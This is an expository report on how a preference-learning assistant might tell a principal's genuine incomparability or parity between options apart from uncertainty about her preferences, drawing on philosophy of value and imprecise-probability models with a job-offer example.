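# Telling genuine incomparability apart from uncertainty about a principal's preferences

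## What it can mean that a system finds no preference between two options

Preference learning, a branch of machine learning, infers what a person wants from her choices, ratings or comparisons. Engineers use it to train robots and large language models, and it matters especially when software acts on behalf of a person, called its principal. A system may have a lot of information about its principal and still find no ranking between two of her options. She may have a preference that the system has not yet learned. Or she may have no preference to learn, because the options serve different things she cares about and her values do not determine how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

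Most formal theories of choice cannot represent a principal who lacks a preference in this way, because they assume completeness, the axiom that for any two options a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built their theory of expected utility on this axiom, though both thought it a dubious idealisation, as Cailloux and Destercke (2017) note in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*. Machine learning largely makes the same assumption. According to Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, the usual methods assume that a person comparing two options can always state a preference or, at most, indifference.

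### Two job offers and four relations

Suppose a software assistant must accept one of two job offers for its principal before both lapse tonight. Offer A scores 8 out of 10 on pay and 2 on free time. Offer B scores 2 on pay and 8 on free time. Assume for now that the scores are accurate and that nothing else about the jobs matters to her.

Offer A pays more and offer B leaves more free time, so which is better depends on the respect in which one compares them. The philosopher Ruth Chang therefore ties every comparison to a "covering consideration", which is what matters in the choice. Here, that is how good the job would be for the principal overall. The possible answers to two yes-or-no questions then give every relation that can hold between the offers.

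| Is A at least as good as B for her? | Is B at least as good as A for her? | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A is better |
| No | Yes | A is worse |
| Yes | Yes | She is indifferent |
| No | No | None of these |

Indifference is a stricter condition than everyday speech suggests. If the principal holds A and B equally good, then even a small improvement to A makes her prefer it to B. If she has no preference between two jobs, and still has none after one of them offers higher pay, she was not indifferent between them. Philosophers have built a well-known argument on this observation.

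In the lecture *Reason and Justice*, the economist Amartya Sen (2016) points out that in the bottom row of the table the answer to both questions is a definite no, so the row is not a failure to answer. Someone who insists that one of the two answers must be yes is making a further demand and needs to give a reason for it. Such a ranking would make decisions easier, but that is no reason to think it exists.

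### Preference gap, parity and incomparability

A principal has a preference gap between two options when she doesn't prefer either one and isn't indifferent between them. The term covers every such case, whatever in her values produces it, so it leaves open the dispute among philosophers about how to explain these cases.

On the traditional view, better, worse and equally good are the only ways two things can compare, so if none of them holds, the two are incomparable. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, argues for a fourth, which she calls parity. Two options are on a par when they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good.

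Chang's account starts from the difference in value between two items. A difference can have a direction, favouring one item over the other, and a size. When one item is better, the difference has a direction and a size above zero. When the items are equally good, it has no direction and its size is zero. Chang claims that a difference can also have a size above zero but no direction, and she calls this parity. Her example is a bowl of lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie. Neither tastes better to the person eating them, but they are far from equal in tastiness, whereas the sorbet is exactly as tasty as itself. Chang calls items incomparable when there is no difference in value between them, not even a difference of zero.

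For the job offers, parity would mean that A and B are both good jobs for the principal, close in overall value, but good in such different ways that neither comes out ahead. Incomparability would mean that no overall comparison exists. Chang thinks this difference matters a great deal for how a person can rationally choose. It matters less for a system that only observes the principal's rankings. In either case she will decline to rank the offers, and may still decline if one salary is raised slightly, so the system can at best detect that a ranking is missing.

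The word "incommensurable" causes some confusion in this literature. For Chang it means only that two things share no unit of measurement, which does not prevent one from being better. Sen makes the same point with fruit. Someone who loves bananas and hates apples can easily choose between them, although no common unit measures the two. Others, including Wang (2025) in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, use the word for what this report calls a preference gap. Pay and free time may well be incommensurable in Chang's sense even for a principal who would take offer A without hesitating.

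### Four situations that look alike from outside

If the assistant asks its principal which offer she prefers and she answers that she can't say, her answer could reflect any of several different states of mind.

She may be indifferent, meaning the offers are equally good for her. She would then be content with a coin toss, and another hundred a month on either offer would make her choose it.

She may know which option she prefers, and the system has not learned it. Perhaps she would take B at once but does not care to discuss it with software, or the question was badly worded. The system could learn her preference by asking a better question or by looking at what she did the last time she changed jobs.

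She may herself be unsure. She may be unsure of the facts, in which case we can no longer assume that the scores are accurate. For example, the 2 for free time in offer A may be based on a rumour about the working hours, and she may know that she would prefer A if the rumour were false and B if it were true. She may also be unsure of her own preferences. She may not know how much she would miss her evenings, or whether her reluctance about A reflects her values or just a tiring week.

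Or she may have a gap, meaning that she knows the hours and the salary, has thought about both until more thought stopped helping, and still neither ranks one offer above the other nor treats them as equal. Wang distinguishes this from doubt. A choice like hers is hard for axiological reasons, which concern how values trade off, while a choice made without knowing enough is hard for epistemic ones. Wang's example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who is torn between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Wang argues that the choice would remain hard even if the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer.

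Behaviour alone reveals little about why someone chooses neither of two options. In an old fable, Buridan's ass stands between two haystacks, goes to neither and starves. Many people think the ass was indifferent. Sen prefers to think that one stack was probably larger or more luscious and that the ass could not work out which. The ass's behaviour would look the same in either case.

This difficulty also arises in systems that learn preferences from choices. In the common set-up, the principal repeatedly picks one of two options, and the system fits a numerical score u to each option so that the scores reproduce her picks as well as possible. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that she picks A over B to 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B))), which rises with u(A) − u(B) and equals one half when the scores are the same. The fitted probability will be near one half if she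 is indifferent and picks at random, or if she has a gap in her preferences but must choose and does so at random. It may also be near one half if the model has seen hardly any relevant data, so the value alone does not show which of these is the case.

The principal's own doubt is a form of ignorance, like the unlearned preference, since there may be a fact about what she prefers. But the system cannot resolve it by asking her, because she does not know the answer, and she will sound exactly like a principal with a gap. It might help if she learned the actual hours from someone who works there, spent a trial day in the office, or took an extra week to think. If one of these produces a firm ranking, she was in doubt. If none does, she may have a gap, or the decisive fact may not have turned up.

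How often this kind of doubt arises depends on the subject. Chang argues that a person has authority over some questions, such as which dessert tastes better to her right now, so her own judgment settles them apart from a small margin of error, which leaves little room for doubt. Doubt is more likely about a choice of job, which depends on years of life that the principal has not yet lived. Doubt and a gap can also occur together. Chang grants that people facing hard choices are usually ignorant of something, but denies that their ignorance must be what makes the choice hard. For example, the principal may be unsure about the hours in offer A, then learn them and find that she still has a gap.

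Whether a case counts as uncertainty or incomparability also depends on how preference is defined. Cailloux and Destercke define it as an intuitive attraction to one option that stays the same over a reasonable stretch of time and under irrelevant changes of context. By that definition, a principal who leans towards A on Monday and B on Tuesday, with no relevant change in between, has no preference between them. If her preference is instead whatever she would settle on after full reflection, the same wavering may reflect ignorance of a preference she does have. The designers of a system that reports incomparability therefore need to state which definition they used.

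### Where the distinction comes from

The best-known version of the distinction is Sen's contrast between tentative and assertive incompleteness, which goes back to his work on maximising behaviour. One theme of *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen 1997) is that people often have to choose before they have finished judging, as when job offers lapse tonight. Incompleteness is tentative when the person has not ranked the two options by the time she must choose, but more information or thought might allow her to. It is assertive when she has finished reasoning and concluded that the options are unranked.

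Sen's later lecture gives an example of the assertive kind, in which a man called Ashraf can stop one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anybody, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Ashraf may reason as carefully as anyone could and still be unable to say that preventing either attack is at least as good as preventing the other. He can rank many other options, and would let Nineveh be destroyed to save the whole of Syria. Sen concludes that nobody can accuse Ashraf of laziness, because his reasoning led him to leave the pair unranked.

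Sen's distinction between tentative and assertive incompleteness only partly matches the one between ignorance and a gap. His distinction separates provisional incompleteness from permanent incompleteness, and he allows that a ranking may stay incomplete for good because of missing information that nobody can obtain in practice. Nobody may be able to find out, for example, whether the company behind offer A will still exist in ten years. The principal's inability to rank the offers would then count as assertive, like a gap, even though it came from ignorance. Sen's scheme also considers only a single reasoner. An assistant and its principal are two parties, so a ranking can be missing from the assistant's model while being complete in her mind.

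Alexis Tsoukiàs and Philippe Vincke drew a related distinction in decision analysis, the field that helps people choose when several criteria conflict. To separate incomplete information from conflicting information, they proposed a formal language with four truth values instead of the usual two in *A new axiomatic foundation of the partial comparability theory* (1995). The statement "A is at least as good as B" can be true, false, unknown (there are no sufficient reasons for or against it) or contradictory (there are sufficient reasons both for and against it).

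Tsoukiàs and Vincke prove that, under their axioms, a logic with n truth values can distinguish at most n(n + 1)/2 relations between two options. Two truth values yield three relations: preference, indifference and incomparability. An analyst who knows nothing about a pair must then record it as incomparable, along with pairs that she knows to be in conflict. Four truth values yield ten relations, including one for "both statements are false" and another for "both statements are unknown".

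In a companion paper, *Extended Preference Structures in MultiCriteria Decision Aid*, Tsoukiàs and Vincke apply the scheme to five examiners who have each partly ranked five candidates. One candidate counts as at least as good as another if three examiners say so and no more than one strictly prefers the other. Several pairs come out as incomparable, one because the examiners supplied too little information and another because their verdicts conflict, but ordinary notation shows both pairs the same way. Tsoukiàs and Vincke also warn that a graded measure of credibility does not help, because a low value for "A is at least as good as B" may reflect either strong evidence against the statement or an absence of evidence. The same warning applies to any system that reduces its information about a pair to one number.

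Drago and colleagues brought this work into machine learning but rearranged it somewhat. They credit Tsoukiàs and Vincke with two sources of incomparability. The first is incomplete data, an ambiguous request, or some irrationality in the person comparing. The second is a conflict that person perceives in the alternatives themselves. But the 1995 paper groups ambiguity and incoherence with conflicting information, along with preferences that have several dimensions. So even researchers who agree that there are two sources divide them slightly differently. Drago and colleagues set out to model only the perceived conflict, and they report that practical systems discard incomparable pairs without separating the sources.

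### What would count as evidence

Cailloux and Destercke distinguish "absence of knowledge" from "knowledge of absence" and show that the choice between them changes how existing data should be interpreted. Suppose the assistant learns that a trusted friend who knows the principal well has established only that she prefers none of the other offers, including B, to A. If the assistant assumes that she has a complete ranking without ties, it can conclude that she prefers A to B, but if it allows for gaps in her ranking, it can conclude only that she does not prefer B to A.

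A system that is uncertain about a principal's preferences spreads its belief over several hypotheses: she prefers A, she prefers B, she is indifferent, or she has a gap, meaning there is nothing to know about how she ranks them. A system that has concluded she has a gap puts nearly all its belief on that last hypothesis. The question is what evidence, if any, should move a system from the first state to the second. An observation favours a gap over the principal's own doubt about her preference only if it is more likely when she has a gap than when she is in doubt. Suppose she answers "I can't decide" nine times in ten in either case. That answer leaves the odds unchanged. Now suppose that after a week of reflection she still gives that answer nine times in ten if she has a gap, but only three times in ten if she was in doubt. Hearing it then would raise the odds of a gap from even to three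 to one. These figures are invented, and a real system would have difficulty estimating them because nobody has a list of people known to have gaps.

The calculation also requires a gap to be among the hypotheses. Wang argues that AI agents designed as optimisers cannot identify gaps. If an agent gives pay a weight w and free time the rest, offer A scores 2 + 6w and offer B scores 8 − 6w. A wins when w is above one half, B wins when it is below, and they tie at exactly one half. No value of w represents a gap. The alternative, Pareto optimisation, is to list every option that no other option beats on all counts. Both jobs go on the list, but they would also be on it if the principal were indifferent or strongly preferred A. Wang's objection is decisive against these two designs, but it does not show that no system could represent a gap. Wang regards the problem as potentially solvable, and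 designers can, for instance, let people answer "incomparable" and fit a model to that answer, as Drago and colleagues do.

A more basic reason the gap might not belong among the hypotheses is that gaps may not exist. Some philosophers and decision theorists, the epistemicists, hold that hard choices are hard only because the chooser does not know which option is better. Wang disagrees and calls theirs a minority position. If the epistemicists are right, a principal who can't rank the two jobs is always unsure which is better and never has a gap, so no evidence should persuade her assistant that she has one.

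## Whether hard comparisons are only a matter of ignorance

The best-known argument against the epistemicists, who attribute every hard choice to ignorance, is the small-improvement argument. Ronald de Sousa introduced it in 1974. Joseph Raz later took it up, and his example of a person choosing between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist is still common in the literature. The argument usually concerns value, or which of two options is better for someone. Applying it to her preferences requires a further step.

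### The small-improvement argument

Take the two job offers again, and let A+ be offer A with an extra £1,000 a year. The argument then runs as follows.

1. A is not better than B.
2. B is not better than A.
3. A+ is better than A.
4. A+ is not better than B.
5. Therefore A and B are not equally good.
6. Therefore A is neither better than B, nor worse, nor equally good.

Premises 1 and 2 record the principal's verdict after thinking about both jobs. Premise 3 is hard to deny, since A+ is the same job as A with more money. Premise 4 assumes that £1,000 is too little to settle a choice between such different working lives. Step 5 follows because things of equal value can replace each other in any comparison. If A and B were equally good, we could replace A with B in premise 3 and get "A+ is better than B", which contradicts premise 4.

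All the comparisons must use the same covering consideration. *Hard Choices* warns that some versions of the argument can equivocate because they add a bonus, such as a beach holiday, that may have no bearing on that consideration.

The conclusion is only that three relations fail to hold. Incomparability follows only if there is no fourth relation, and Ruth Chang holds that there is one. If the argument succeeds, epistemicism is false whether or not there is a fourth relation.

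Step 5 also relies on transitivity, and Thomas Raleigh shows that someone who trusts completeness more than transitivity can use the same cases to reject transitivity instead. Suppose one of the three relations must always hold. Then A and B are equally good, since neither is better, and so are A+ and B. But A+ is better than A, so "equally good" is not transitive. Raleigh concludes that the argument achieves nothing unless we already have a reason to give up completeness rather than transitivity. We have a fairly good reason, because if A has exactly the value of B, and B exactly the value of A+, it is difficult to see how A+ could have more value than A.

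### The objection from ignorance

Donald Regan raised the main objection to Raz's argument in 1989. Premises 1, 2 and 4 are all negative, and the evidence for them is that a careful person fails to find either option better. But someone who didn't know the true ranking would also fail to find A+ better than B, so this failure doesn't show that A+ isn't better.

Ignorance alone can produce this pattern, as an invented example shows. Suppose the jobs have exact values for the principal, 50 for A, 51 for A+ and 54 for B, but her judgement can be off by as much as ten points when she compares two very different jobs. She will be unable to rank either A or A+ against B. She will still see that A+ beats A, because any mistake she makes about the colleagues or the hours affects both equally. She will therefore accept all four premises, although premise 2 is false and B is better than A by four points.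 Experimenters who test people with small improvements have the same difficulty telling incomparability from ignorance.

In *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments*, Chrisoula Andreou considers variations on the small-improvement argument in which the improvement is huge, and finds them more promising than the original. If an improvement of £50,000 a year still did not settle the choice, an epistemicist would have to suppose that the principal's judgement was off by at least that much. That is harder to believe, though not impossible for a choice that will shape decades of her life.

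Moon (2018), in *Value Incommensurability and Practical Reason*, argues that people who have all the facts and still cannot decide may not know how the facts combine. Bad grammar usually makes a novel worse, but it improves *Huckleberry Finn* by capturing how the characters speak. Confidence makes a teacher better up to a point and worse beyond it. Moon compares these cases to drugs whose joint effect is larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Similarly, the principal may know the exact salary and hours of both jobs and still not know how much free time adds to a life with that salary and those colleagues.

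Johan Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza raised a different objection in *Conflicting Reasons in the Small-Improvement Argument* (2010), which is about whether rationality requires a person's preferences to be complete. They claimed that the argument's two main premises conflict, so nobody should accept both. In *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011), Erik Carlson argued that changing one premise removes the conflict. Even if Carlson is right, Regan's objection remains, because making the premises consistent does not show that anyone knows them to be true.

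### Comparisons in which the chooser seems to know everything

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, replies with a case that leaves little room for ignorance. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and judge that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea tastes better to you than the first, but not better than the coffee. You have tasted all three, and Chang treats you as an authority on your own taste. An epistemicist would have to say that one of the drinks may taste better to you even though you can't discover this, which Chang finds incredible.

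Whether this begs the question depends on how far your authority over your own tastes extends. If you sincerely judge that the tea tastes better, that may well make it so. Chang needs this authority to cover negative judgements too, so that judging "neither tastes better" also makes it so. An epistemicist can accept the authority for positive judgements but reject it for negative ones, arguing that people often overlook things about their own experience. Chang allows that a difference in taste can be too slight to notice, but replies that coffee and tea taste very different, so noticing isn't the problem. However, the taster has to notice which drink is more pleasant, and that can be hard even when the flavours are easy to tell apart.

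*Hard Choices* runs the same test on the pie and the sorbet, and recommends that, if the improvement to the pie falls within your margin of error, you make it bigger until you are sure that the new pie is better than the old one. But the improvement may still be smaller than your margin of error for comparing pie with sorbet, which may be much wider. So the example does not refute epistemicism, but it makes the view harder to accept, because the epistemicist has to posit a hidden fact about what tastes better to you that neither your experience nor your considered judgement reveals.

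For comparisons without such authority, Chang describes a hiring committee that must decide which of two philosophers, Aye and Bea, has shown more talent in her writing so far. The members read everything, argue at length, consult opinion from around the world, and conclude that neither has shown more talent. According to Chang, they have positive evidence for this conclusion, not merely a lack of evidence for either candidate. An epistemicist must say that they are mistaken, that people make the same mistake constantly, and that nobody has explained why.

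Moon suggests that the committee may know the writings thoroughly without knowing how originality, clarity and rigour combine into overall talent in these two cases. Its agreement would be impressive only if such agreement were common among experts who had read everything and reached the verdict for the same reasons. If they reached it for different reasons, they disagree about how talent works, as one would expect of people who don't know. Moon thinks the committee should remain unsure whether it is ignorant or faces a real gap, and that the same holds for nearly every case in this literature.

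*Hard Choices* responds to such doubts by lowering the standard of proof. On your way to work you can be "practically certain" that you turned off the kitchen lights, meaning confident enough, given what is at stake, not to go back. You could be practically certain in the same way that neither of two options is better and that they aren't equal. That standard is sensible for deciding how to act, but meeting it still takes evidence. Your memory of flicking the switch is evidence because you are more likely to have it if the lights are off. Regan's complaint was that you are just as likely to fail to find a better option when there is one, so the failure isn't evidence that there is none.

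Chang also has a version of the argument that does not depend on anyone's verdict about a particular pair. It starts with a version of job A so badly paid that it is worse than B, then adds one dollar at a time until it is better than B. If a single dollar can never turn a worse job into a better one, some version along the way must be neither worse nor better. That version cannot be equal to B, because then fifty cents less would make it worse than B and fifty cents more would make it better, so a single dollar would turn a worse job into a better one.

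An epistemicist will deny the premise that a dollar can never make the difference. On this view, A and B are equally good at exactly one salary, and a dollar more or less than that makes one better than the other. We find this hard to believe because we don't know what that salary is. The premise also resembles a step in the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something less. This resemblance has led several philosophers to suspect that hard comparisons have more to do with language than with value.

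### Hard comparisons as vagueness

John Broome, in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997), argues that hard comparisons are borderline cases of the vague expression "better than", just as a man with some hair left may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. If we compare job B with versions of job A at every salary, A is worse at the low end, better at the high end, and hard to compare with B in between. Someone who believes in genuine incomparability holds that "A is better than B" is false in this middle range, while Broome holds that it is neither true nor false.

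Broome argues from the edges of the zone, which seem blurred. Suppose the zone contained jobs that are definitely neither better nor worse than B. Near its upper edge there would then be a job that is definitely not worse than B, but it would be unclear whether that job is better. Broome's collapsing principle is that if it is false that B is better than this job, and not false that this job is better than B, then this job is better than B. The unclear case would therefore be clear after all, so a zone of definite gaps would need perfectly sharp edges. Broome thinks it more plausible that the comparison is vague throughout the zone.

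Philosophers dispute the collapsing principle. A defender of parity can reply that a job near the upper edge may be a borderline case between "better than B" and "on a par with B". If so, ruling out that B is better does not show that the job is better.

If Broome is right, the small-improvement argument proves less than it seems to. In a borderline case, "A is better than B" is not true, but it would be wrong to assert that A is not better than B, because that statement has no truth value either. Espinoza objects for a related reason in *The small improvement argument* (2008), saying that the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy caused by vague words.

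Chang offers two reasons to think that hard comparisons are not borderline cases. First, we are about as willing to call a half-bald man bald as not bald, but with Aye and Bea, we lean towards saying that Aye is not more talented, without also leaning towards saying that she is. Second, suppose Jack and Jill know all the relevant facts and must sort cases into "true" and "false" with nothing at stake. If Jack calls the half-bald man bald and Jill calls him not bald, they have no real disagreement, and either could have tossed a coin. If they disagree about whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, they have a real disagreement that a coin toss would not settle.

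Someone who explains hard comparisons by vagueness can answer that words such as "creative" or "good" are always open to argument, even in their borderline cases. Chang replies that all existing accounts of vagueness let us settle borderline cases by stipulation, so her opponents would need a new one. That is fair, but Chang also asks us to accept a new relation between values, so both sides must add something unfamiliar to explain the same cases.

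Even if a comparison is vague, it may have a hidden answer. Timothy Williamson and Roy Sorensen defend an epistemic theory of vagueness, on which a precise number of hairs separates the bald from the rest, but nobody can know what it is. If they are right, and Broome is right that hard comparisons are borderline cases, there may be a correct ranking of the two jobs that no amount of information or reflection could reveal.

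### The case for full comparability

Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl go further in *The Case for Comparability* (2022), arguing that comparability holds for every comparative in ordinary language, including "better than". Most of their arguments appeal to inferences that look plainly valid and seem to require comparability. One principle in this debate is that if A is a good job and B is not, then A is a better job than B. Now suppose that A and B are incomparable, but A is a good job and B is not. The principle implies that A is better than B, which contradicts the assumption that they are incomparable.

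The best reply is to question whether the line could fall between A and B. If nothing ranks A against B, there may be no acceptable standard for "good job" that A meets and B fails. Alternatively, the inference may be reliable for height and weight, where only one quantity matters, but fail when a word combines several. However, people freely use the inference with words like "creative" and "good" and never seem to notice an exception, which counts against this reply. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that one of the three relations holds between the jobs, not that the principal or anyone else could find out which.

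Forrester (2022), in *Epistemicism and Commensurability*, defends the view that hard comparisons have hidden answers because it requires less unexplained structure. On the line of salaries, an epistemicist needs only one point where A becomes better than B, while a believer in gaps needs a zone and has to explain why it begins and ends where it does. Forrester also claims that only epistemicists can adequately explain where hard comparisons arise. They are most common between very different things that are close in overall value, which is also where we would expect our judgement to be least reliable.

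Someone who believes in gaps can also explain this. If our values leave the rate of exchange between pay and free time partly open, we will have trouble comparing two jobs that differ greatly in both but are otherwise well matched. The point about structure is harder to answer, since something still has to determine how far open the rate is. But it has less force for a person's preferences, because her upbringing and experience may have shaped how much pay she would accept for an evening without ever fixing an exact amount.

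### Several permissible orderings

Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz make this idea of a partly open rate more precise in *Degrees of Commensurability and the Repugnant Conclusion* (2022). On their account, one option is better than another when it ranks higher in every preference ordering that a reasonable person may have. When these orderings disagree, the options are incommensurable, and the share of orderings that agree measures how close the options come to being commensurable.

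Suppose that a reasonable person comparing the two job offers may give pay any weight w from 0.45 to 0.55, with the rest going to free time. As before, A wins when w is above one half and B wins when it is below. The permissible orderings disagree, so neither job is better, and they are not equally good. If A's pay score rises from 8 to 8.2, the improved job beats the original at every permissible weight, but it beats B only when w is above roughly 0.49. All four premises of the small-improvement argument are therefore true. If we count equal stretches of the interval equally, the share of orderings that favour A over B has risen from 50 to about 58 per cent. Once A's pay score passes about 9.3, A wins at every permissible weight, and the two jobs are no longer incomparable.

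The account explains, without appealing to ignorance, why large improvements settle a hard choice and small ones do not. Its weak point is the list of permissible orderings. An epistemicist will ask why a weight of 0.45 is permissible and 0.44 is not, and may suspect that the interval reflects only how poorly we know the correct weight. Hájek and Rabinowicz can let the interval's boundaries be vague, but then they have to explain vague boundaries of the kind Broome used to argue against gaps.

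On this account, a principal can prefer one of two options even if they are incomparable in value. If several orderings are permissible, she may have adopted one of them. She may care a little more about her evenings and firmly prefer B, while agreeing that a friend who prefers A is not mistaken.

### From what is better to what the principal prefers

Someone who denies all gaps in value can still accept gaps in preference, because a lack of preference is a fact about the person, not the jobs. Forrester could hold that one of the offers is better for the principal, or that they are equally good, and agree that the principal has formed no attitude that ranks them. An epistemicist may regard such a gap as a failure of rationality, but an assistant that wants to know what the principal prefers still has to represent it.

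De Sousa's original argument was about preference. In that form, its premises are that the principal does not prefer A to B, does not prefer B to A, prefers A+ to A, and does not prefer A+ to B. Chang's appeal to authority works better for these premises than for claims about which job is better, because a person is usually a better judge of her own preferences than of the merits of a career. She can still be wrong about them. For instance, she may say she has no preference but be disappointed when someone turns down B for her.

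The arguments about comparatives don't show that a principal has complete preferences in the sense that matters to an assistant. "Wants more" is a comparative, so if every comparative obeys comparability, she either wants one job more than the other or wants both equally. But a preference can guide a choice only if it is reasonably stable and plays some part in how she decides, and a minute difference in how strongly she wants two things may meet neither condition.

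The greater difficulty is that a person may lack a preference because she is ignorant about value. Suppose the principal believes that one of the jobs would be better for her but cannot tell which, and for that reason prefers neither. She truthfully reports that she has no preference, and by Cailloux and Destercke's definition she has none. But a conversation with a future colleague might give her one by tomorrow, so if her preference is whatever she would settle on after reflection, she may already have one that nobody has found yet. Another principal might have no preference because she has concluded that nothing makes either job better, and she does not expect to discover anything that would give her one.

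The assistant could ask which of these describes her. Her answer would help predict whether she will keep looking for information, but it would not establish whether there is a ranking to find. She may be searching for one that does not exist, or she may have given up on one that she would have found with a few more days of thought.

### What each view leaves to learn

The views disagree about whether the jobs have a correct ranking, and so about what an assistant could still find out.

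| View of the hard comparison | Is there a correct ranking of the jobs? | What remains to be learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance that inquiry can remove | Yes, possibly a tie | The ranking itself, through better information or more thought |
| Ignorance that no inquiry can remove | Yes, possibly a tie | Nothing more about this pair, though larger improvements may give a clear answer |
| Vagueness with no hidden answer | No definite one | Roughly where the clear cases begin |
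| Parity or incomparability | No | That a ranking is missing, and how large an improvement would produce one |
| Several permissible orderings | None that everyone must accept | Which permissible ordering, if any, the principal has adopted |

No argument so far has ruled out any of these views. The case against epistemicism depends on negative judgements that ignorance could also produce, while the case for it depends on disputed inferences and a preference for simple structure that may not suit human psychology. Moon holds that someone facing an apparently incomparable pair should give some probability to ignorance and some to a real gap, and adds that even people who feel sure usually keep a small doubt. His argument concerns human choosers, but it applies at least as strongly to an assistant, because an assistant also has to infer the principal's attitudes from the outside.

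Certainty would also prevent the assistant from learning. In the earlier example, indecision after a week of reflection was three times as likely if there was a gap as if there was not. An assistant that began with a 20 per cent probability of a gap should now raise it to about 43 per cent. An assistant that assumes gaps never exist starts at zero and stays there however many weeks she reflects. One that treats every hard comparison as a gap will miss a preference that she could have discovered.

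The starting probabilities can differ between choices. The principal's "neither" counts for a lot when the question is which dessert she would enjoy now, so a gap should get a fairly high probability there. Ignorance should get a higher probability when the choice involves a career she has never tried.

No amount of evidence about her can remove all of this uncertainty. She would answer, hesitate and choose in the same way whether the jobs had a ranking that nobody could ever discover or no ranking at all, so observing her cannot provide evidence for one possibility over the other. She can give the assistant evidence about whether further inquiry would produce a preference, which is a narrower question than whether one of the jobs is really better.

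## Two readings of a set of probabilities or utilities

To distinguish its own uncertainty from a real gap in the principal's preferences, an assistant needs a model of her that can leave two offers unranked. A model that gives each offer a single score cannot do this. The usual remedy is to use a set of models and conclude that she prefers an offer only if every model in the set agrees. The set may represent the assistant's uncertainty about her preferences or a gap in the preferences themselves.

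### Credal sets and utility sets

A credal set is a set of probability distributions used in place of a single one. Suppose the principal has heard a rumour that offer A comes with long hours, and her evidence supports only a range of probabilities for it, from 0.3 to 0.7. Her credal set then contains every distribution that gives the rumour a probability in that range. A utility set likewise replaces a single utility function with several, each of which assigns every outcome a number for how much she values it.

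The most common rule for comparing options with a set of probabilities or utilities is unanimity, under which a person prefers one option to another only if it comes out higher on every member of the set. If the members rank two options differently, the options are unranked. Robert Aumann began this line of work in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), which represents incomplete preferences with a single utility function. Cailloux and Destercke explain that an option the person prefers always has the higher utility, but she need not prefer every option that has a higher utility, so the function does not show which options she leaves unranked. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed in 2004 that a set of utility functions can. In their theory, one gamble is at least as good as another for her exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function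 in the set.

For the job offers, with w again as the weight on pay, A scores 2 + 6w and B scores 8 − 6w, so A's score minus B's is 12w − 6. If the set contains every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, this difference ranges from −1.2 to 1.2, so the offers are unranked.

Now let A's pay score be p instead of 8. The difference becomes (p + 4)w − 6, which at a weight of 0.4 reaches zero when p is 11. A's pay score must therefore rise from 8 to 11 before A scores at least as high as B at every weight. With the narrower interval of 0.45 to 0.55 used earlier, about 9.3 was enough. Scores are out of ten, so 11 means a salary above the range the scale was meant to cover, and no ordinary raise would settle the choice. B scores at least as high as A at every weight once A's pay score falls to 6.

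Utility sets can be much wider than this. Cailloux and Destercke point out that a rule called stochastic dominance ranks one gamble above another exactly when the first has higher expected utility under every utility function that puts the outcomes in the same order, whatever the gaps between them. With three outcomes listed from best to worst, a gamble with chances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 beats one with chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under every such function. A gamble with chances of 0.7, 0 and 0.3 is unranked against both because it has a higher chance of both the best outcome and the worst.

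Storing only a range for each probability, instead of the whole set of distributions, loses information. *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (Walley, 1999) gives the example of someone who judges that a football team is no more likely to win than not, that a win is at least as likely as a draw, and that a draw is at least as likely as a loss. The distributions that fit these judgements put the probability of a win between 1/3 and 1/2 and that of a draw between 1/4 and 1/2. But those ranges also allow a win at 1/3 and a draw at 1/2, which contradicts the judgement that a win is at least as likely as a draw. An assistant that kept only the ranges would treat a bet on a win and a bet on a draw as unranked, although the person had ranked them.

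### One unknown weight or a whole interval

The interval from 0.4 to 0.6 can mean two things. On the epistemic reading, the principal gives pay one exact weight, and the assistant knows only that it lies somewhere in the interval. On the ontic reading, she has no exact weight, and the whole interval represents her attitude to pay.

The two readings differ in how the assistant should treat her answers. Suppose it asks which offer she prefers and she says "A". On the epistemic reading, her answer narrows the set to weights above 0.5, and further questions can narrow it again. On the ontic reading, her answer contradicts the interval, because someone whose attitude includes weights on both sides of 0.5 does not prefer A. Either the assistant had the wrong interval or she has changed her mind.

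Now suppose she says "neither". On the ontic reading, this is a complete answer, as the interval predicts, and the set doesn't change. On the epistemic reading, it could mean that her weight is exactly 0.5 and the offers are tied. Otherwise she has declined to answer or doesn't know her own weight, and the assistant has learned little about it.

The two readings also differ on how her preference changes with salary. If she has one exact weight, her preference switches from B to A at a single pay score somewhere between 6 and 11. If the interval is her attitude, she has no preference anywhere between those scores. But someone who is unsure of her own weight may also answer "neither" all the way from 6 to 11.

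The terms "ontic" and "epistemic" come from *Statistical reasoning with set-valued information* (Couso and Dubois, 2014), which applies them to sets of every kind. If a woman speaks English, French and Spanish, the set of those three languages is ontic, because it is a fact about her and all three belong in it. An interval is epistemic if, for example, we know only that a president was born between 1950 and 1960. Exactly one date in that interval is correct, and the interval will shrink as we find out more.

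Couso and Dubois show that the reading affects which statistics one may compute. An assistant might have an interval of weights for each of 100 principals who face the same two offers. For 30 of them the interval lies wholly above 0.5, for 20 wholly below, and for 50 it includes weights on both sides. If the intervals are the principals' attitudes, exactly 30 of them prefer A and 50 have a gap. If each interval contains one correct weight, we know only that between 30 and 80 of them prefer A.

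### Imprecise and indeterminate probabilities

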